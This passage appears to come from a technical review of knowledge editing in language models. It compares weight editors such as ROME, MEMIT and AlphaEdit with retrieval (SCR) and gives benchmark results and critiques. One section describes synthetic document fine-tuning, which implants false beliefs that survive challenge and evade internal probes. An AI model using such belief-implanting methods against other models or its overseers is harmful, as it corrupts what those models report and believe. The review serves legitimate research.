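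However, the edits worked poorly at every model size. Llama-3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters scored roughly 20% to 35% after editing, on questions where guessing scores 25%. Luo and colleagues describe edits to narrow details as nearly perfect, but average accuracy in their plot stays below 24% at all three levels. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B with ten examples, they report 25% accuracy for editing and 16.7% for LoRA fine-tuning, neither of which is better than guessing. The finding about unrelated knowledge is more secure, because scores on the MMLU questions were well above chance.

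They also asked the edited models open questions and had GPT-4o classify the failures. In 35% of cases the edit also changed something it shouldn't have, as when changing the date of the DNA discovery also changed the date for RNA. In 30% the model contradicted itself, and in 20% it kept the old answer. Historical facts were harder to edit than facts from biology, economics or physics. When asked about the fact in the reverse direction, the models mostly still gave the old answer, as one would expect from editing methods that store the new fact under the subject's key.

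The largest models that anyone can now download are much larger than any of these. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. A 123-billion-parameter model is about an eighth of that size, roughly as GPT-NeoX was to GPT-3 in 2022. Most recent editing papers use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.

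### Weight editing against retrieval

A model that follows its prompt well can be given a new fact in the prompt, without changing its weights. He, Song and Sun (2025) built a simple method for this, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), in *Knowledge Updating?* SCR stores the new facts as text. When a question arrives, a search program retrieves the stored facts that look most relevant, and the language model checks whether any of them applies to the question. If one does, SCR adds it to the prompt. Otherwise the model answers as usual. SERAC had a similar design, but it needed a trained classifier and passed questions covered by an edit to a separate small model. SCR needs no training and uses the main model both to check relevance and to answer.

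Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared weight editing with SCR in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. All three of SCR's inventors worked on the paper, and the subtitle of their earlier paper included "No More Model Editing!", so the group had a stake in the result. But it used the stricter kind of scoring, in which the models wrote their own answers and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether these agreed with the reference answers. Human reviewers agreed with Qwen's judgments in 96% of the 250 cases they checked.

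The main experiments wrote a whole set of zsRE facts into each model, one after another. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
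| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

Specificity is the share of unrelated questions the model answered correctly, and the unedited model scored only 14.3%. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave about two fifths fewer correct answers, a smaller loss than its low score alone suggests. Portability was also low before editing, but the edits were supposed to raise it. AlphaEdit raised it by less than five points, and the edited model could usually repeat a new fact but could seldom use it. SCR raised portability by almost 43 points.

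The zeros for the older methods reflect the length of the sequence. Efficacy on the same model fell at very different points:

| Edits in sequence | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 18% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 0% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 0% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 0% | 83% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 0% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

MEMIT worked steadily through 500 edits but had collapsed by 1,000. It was designed to write many facts together rather than in a long run of single edits, though an operator may well use single edits to keep a model up to date.

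AlphaEdit also depended heavily on its settings. Changing the strength of one penalty raised its efficacy from 37.2% to 66.7% on the same facts. With either setting, it failed almost completely on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B. Cheng and colleagues had measured a score of 84.3% for AlphaEdit on Llama-2-7B after 10,000 zsRE edits, so the Llama-2 family alone can't explain the failure. The two tests used different model versions, code and scoring.

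Ren and colleagues repeated the tests on two somewhat larger models. Single ROME edits succeeded 57.4% of the time on Llama-2-13B and 68.5% on Qwen3-14B, no better than on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. With sequential edits, ROME scored below 1% on both models. These results don't suggest that larger models are easier to edit, but a range of 8 to 14 billion parameters across different model families is too narrow to show much about the effect of size.

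Qwen3-14B is also an exception to the paper's claim that retrieval did better under every condition. For single edits to that model, SCR's efficacy was only 49.3%, well below ROME's, though its portability was much higher (34.7% against 5.5%). With the whole set of facts in its memory, SCR's efficacy was 85.4%. Efficacy should be at least as high with only one fact in memory, because there are no others to confuse it with, so something probably went wrong in the single-edit test.

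Retrieval also had side effects. The group checked how many answers to unrelated questions stayed the same word for word. After the whole sequence of edits, 46.0% did with SCR, 1.3% with AlphaEdit and 100% with GRACE. A reworded answer can still be correct, which is presumably why SCR lost nothing on the looser measure.

Retrieval also worked less well on a model with edited weights. When the group wrote all the facts into Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaEdit and then added SCR, portability was 26.8%, compared with 46.4% for SCR on the unedited model. After MEMIT or ROME, adding retrieval did not restore the model's performance at all. The weight changes had evidently damaged the model's ability to use a fact given in the prompt. The efficacy score alone would understate this damage, since AlphaEdit with SCR had 81.9% efficacy, close to the 84.4% for SCR alone.

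The gap was also wide for events, which involve several facts at once. On Llama-3.1-8B, SCR correctly answered 53.0% of questions about a series of new events and AlphaEdit 14.2%, compared with 7.1% before any update. The comparison favoured retrieval because SCR received the full description of each event, while the weight editors received fact triples that GPT-4o had extracted from it. In one example in the extraction instructions, a man founds a company in Bergen and appoints its chief executive. The triples leave out Bergen, so an editor given them could not learn where the company was founded.

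Unlike weight editing, retrieval adds time to every answer. AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit, after which the model answered a question in 0.83 seconds. The retrieval method SCR added facts instantly but took 1.67 seconds per answer with 100 facts stored. At those rates, making 100 edits with AlphaEdit would save time overall after about 1,700 questions. A popular service would pass that number almost immediately, so weight editing would be the faster choice if it did no damage to the model.

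### Editing models that reason in writing

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To see how edits fare in such a model, Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained on reasoning. They made 100 single edits, each to a fresh copy:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
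| ROME | 36.0% | 42.0% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| MEND | 36.0% | 42.0% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| SCR | 85.0% | 84.0% | 15.5% | 41.9% |

ROME's efficacy was less than half of the 80% it had reached on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models are the same size, so the difference most likely comes from the reasoning.

The written reasoning shows how edits fail. One edit named Dagobert, a Frankish king, as the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. The edited model first wrote "Dagobert?", as intended, but then wrote that Eteocles must have been a Frank and ended with another Frankish king, Clovis I. Another edit made Darius III of Persia the spouse of Atreus, a mythical Greek king. The model started from Darius, then wrote that Atreus was a Greek name and concluded that there was no record of such a marriage.

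In both cases the edit controlled the first words of the answer, and the model then checked them against its other knowledge. A short answer leaves no room for this check. The efficacy scores in the early papers often depend on a few words after the prompt, so they would have counted both edits as successes.

Other failures had less to do with checking. After an edit that placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax", the model treated Hornax as the name of the star and answered "Hercules". After an edit that named William Walker Scranton as Kanye West's child, its answer strayed from the question to a film role that West never played.

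Reasoning also seems to have helped the model work out the consequences of an edit. ROME's portability was 18.0% on the reasoning model but only 9% for single edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even though fewer edits worked on the reasoning model. Ren and colleagues don't remark on this difference. It fits the earlier finding that GPT-J answered multi-hop questions more accurately when it wrote out the intermediate facts. But the reasoning model could write up to 1,024 tokens, compared with 50 for the ordinary model, and a longer output has more chances to include the right answer.

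With most weight editors, longer sequences of edits destroyed the model's ability to reason. Its average score on five sets of mathematics problems was 53.5% before editing. The score fell to 50.7% after 10 ROME edits and to zero after 100. With MEND, it was already zero after 10 edits. AlphaEdit left it practically unchanged, at 53.1% after 100 edits. At least for sequences of this length, AlphaEdit is an exception to the paper's conclusion that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities.

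### The argument from weak directions

Ren and colleagues think the damage follows from the geometry of a model's internal representations, in which case no editor that changes weights could fully avoid it. They start from a layer's output vectors for many ordinary inputs and find the perpendicular directions along which these vectors vary. Some directions vary a great deal and others hardly at all. For direction k, the typical size of the variation is

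sₖ = σₖ / √n

where n is the number of inputs and σₖ is the direction's singular value, a measure of its total strength over all of them. If an edit shifts the output by cₖ along that direction, the relative change is

Rₖ = |cₖ| / sₖ

Suppose an edit shifts the output by 0.01 in two directions, one where the output normally varies by 1 and another where it normally varies by 0.0001. The shift is 1% of the usual variation in the first direction, and probably goes unnoticed, but it is 100 times the usual variation in the second. In the worst case, when successive edits all push the same way, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

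Mathematically, this is little more than the definition of R. The substantive claim is that large relative changes in weak directions harm the model, which depends on whether later layers use those directions. Ren and colleagues accept that a large R doesn't by itself imply failure. As evidence of a link, they compared typical values of R with efficacy at nine points in a sequence of edits. The rank correlation was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. The strong correlations don't establish much, because R rises and efficacy falls as edits accumulate, and any other quantity that grew with the number of edits would have given a similar result.

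A more serious objection is that, in their own data, R is not a useful warning of collapse. After a single AlphaEdit edit to the DeepSeek model, 4,095 of the 4,096 directions had an R above 1, the supposed danger level, in most of the layers they measured. Yet the same model could take 100 such edits and still do mathematics as well as before.

Some of the measurements also look unreliable. In Llama-2-13B, a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit apparently changed the output of layer 20 by the same average amount, 8.04, and the figures for the three editors nearly match at other layers up to 30. Three different editors should not produce such similar changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, one measure of how far the original directions survived AlphaEdit was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. Accumulating damage would not disappear and then return. A difference between measurement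 runs, unrelated to the edits, could produce both patterns.

Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say that their results don't rule out better weight editors. The benchmark results don't depend on the theory. NAS and similar methods last much longer by controlling the size of the updates, which suggests that at least some of the collapse comes from how the older editors write facts rather than from a limit on all weight editors.

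### Training on synthetic documents

Another alternative is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes many documents that treat a chosen fact as true, and researchers train the target model on them. A fact about the Space Needle might appear in invented travel guides, news reports and histories of architecture. These documents give the model the varied wordings, and some of the consequences, that a single training sentence lacks.

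Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) compared this method with weight editing and prompting in *Believe It or Not*. They asked how deeply a model believes an implanted fact, and broke the question into three parts:

- whether the fact affects related reasoning, including rough numerical estimates several logical steps away from it;
- whether it survives when the model examines its own answer or someone challenges it;
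- whether simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states find that it resembles facts the model really knows.

Neither simple prompting nor editing particular weights implanted facts deeply. Training on synthetic documents often did, producing beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge. It worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world, where the resulting beliefs were brittle and classifiers could distinguish them from genuine ones.

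The result for weight editors is consistent with the way the reasoning model reconsidered its answers about Dagobert and Darius. The result for prompting can be reconciled with SCR's success because the two studies set different standards. SCR only needs the model to follow its prompt and give users the right answer. Slocum and colleagues wanted the model to keep asserting the fact when challenged and to represent it as true. Following the prompt could be enough for someone updating the name of a prime minister, but someone studying how a model acts on a false belief would need it to meet Slocum and colleagues' standard.

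Synthetic documents also ease a problem that Hase, Hofweber and colleagues raised, which is that edits come without any background. The documents can explain how the Space Needle came to be in London and describe what else would be different. But this approach requires training on many examples, which editing was meant to avoid. It also doesn't test where a model stores a fact, because training can change weights throughout the network.

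### Access to the largest models

Outside researchers can now download the weights of some very large models, such as Kimi K2, but hardware is still a problem. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about 2,000 gigabytes for its weights alone. Meng and colleagues used 48-gigabyte cards for MEMIT. One card was enough for GPT-J, but Llama-3-70B would need three and a trillion-parameter model would need 42.

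Many very large models also have a different design, called a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many separate MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. ROME assumes that a layer has one matrix to edit. In a mixture of experts, rewording the question might send the subject's last token to a different expert, which the edit didn't change. Results from GPT-J can't show how often this would happen.

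Only the leading companies themselves can trace or edit facts in the weights of their closed models. In 2025, Anthropic traced factual recall in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, an experiment that outside researchers couldn't have run. Outside researchers can still test methods that work through the prompt, such as SCR, on any model that answers questions, which gives retrieval an advantage in research as well as in use.

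Companies that serve a model to many users also have a reason to prefer methods that change its weights, such as ROME, MEMIT and MEND. These leave the model's structure unchanged, so the edited model runs on the same system at the same speed. Li and colleagues point out that GRACE and SERAC add parts that standard high-speed serving programs can't handle. For Llama-2-7B, the MMLU test took 103 minutes with one such program and 840 minutes without it. Li and colleagues nevertheless judged existing editors impractical for production, because most could make only a few dozen edits before the model's general abilities suffered.

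Researchers disagree about how much they can still learn from small models. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), at the University of Cagliari, used only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*. They asked whether a second edit can undo a first, and found that both edits usually left the model stable, although ROME occasionally caused a collapse. They defend using GPT-2 XL on the grounds that it is small enough for controlled experiments on individual edits and close study of their local effects. Using the same models as the original ROME and MEMIT papers also makes the results easier to compare.

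Luo and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that small-scale, isolated tests are part of the reason researchers still understand so little about how language models update knowledge. They found that larger models need more examples per edit, which experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J alone could easily miss. Caddeo and colleagues included GPT-J to see whether size matters, but comparing models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters covers only a small part of the range of model sizes.

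A small model is suitable for checking a claim about small models, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues did when they tested the localization claim on GPT-J. But finding out whether an edit would survive in a model that reasons at length requires testing such a model, since an 80% success rate on one 8-billion-parameter Llama fell to 36% on another.
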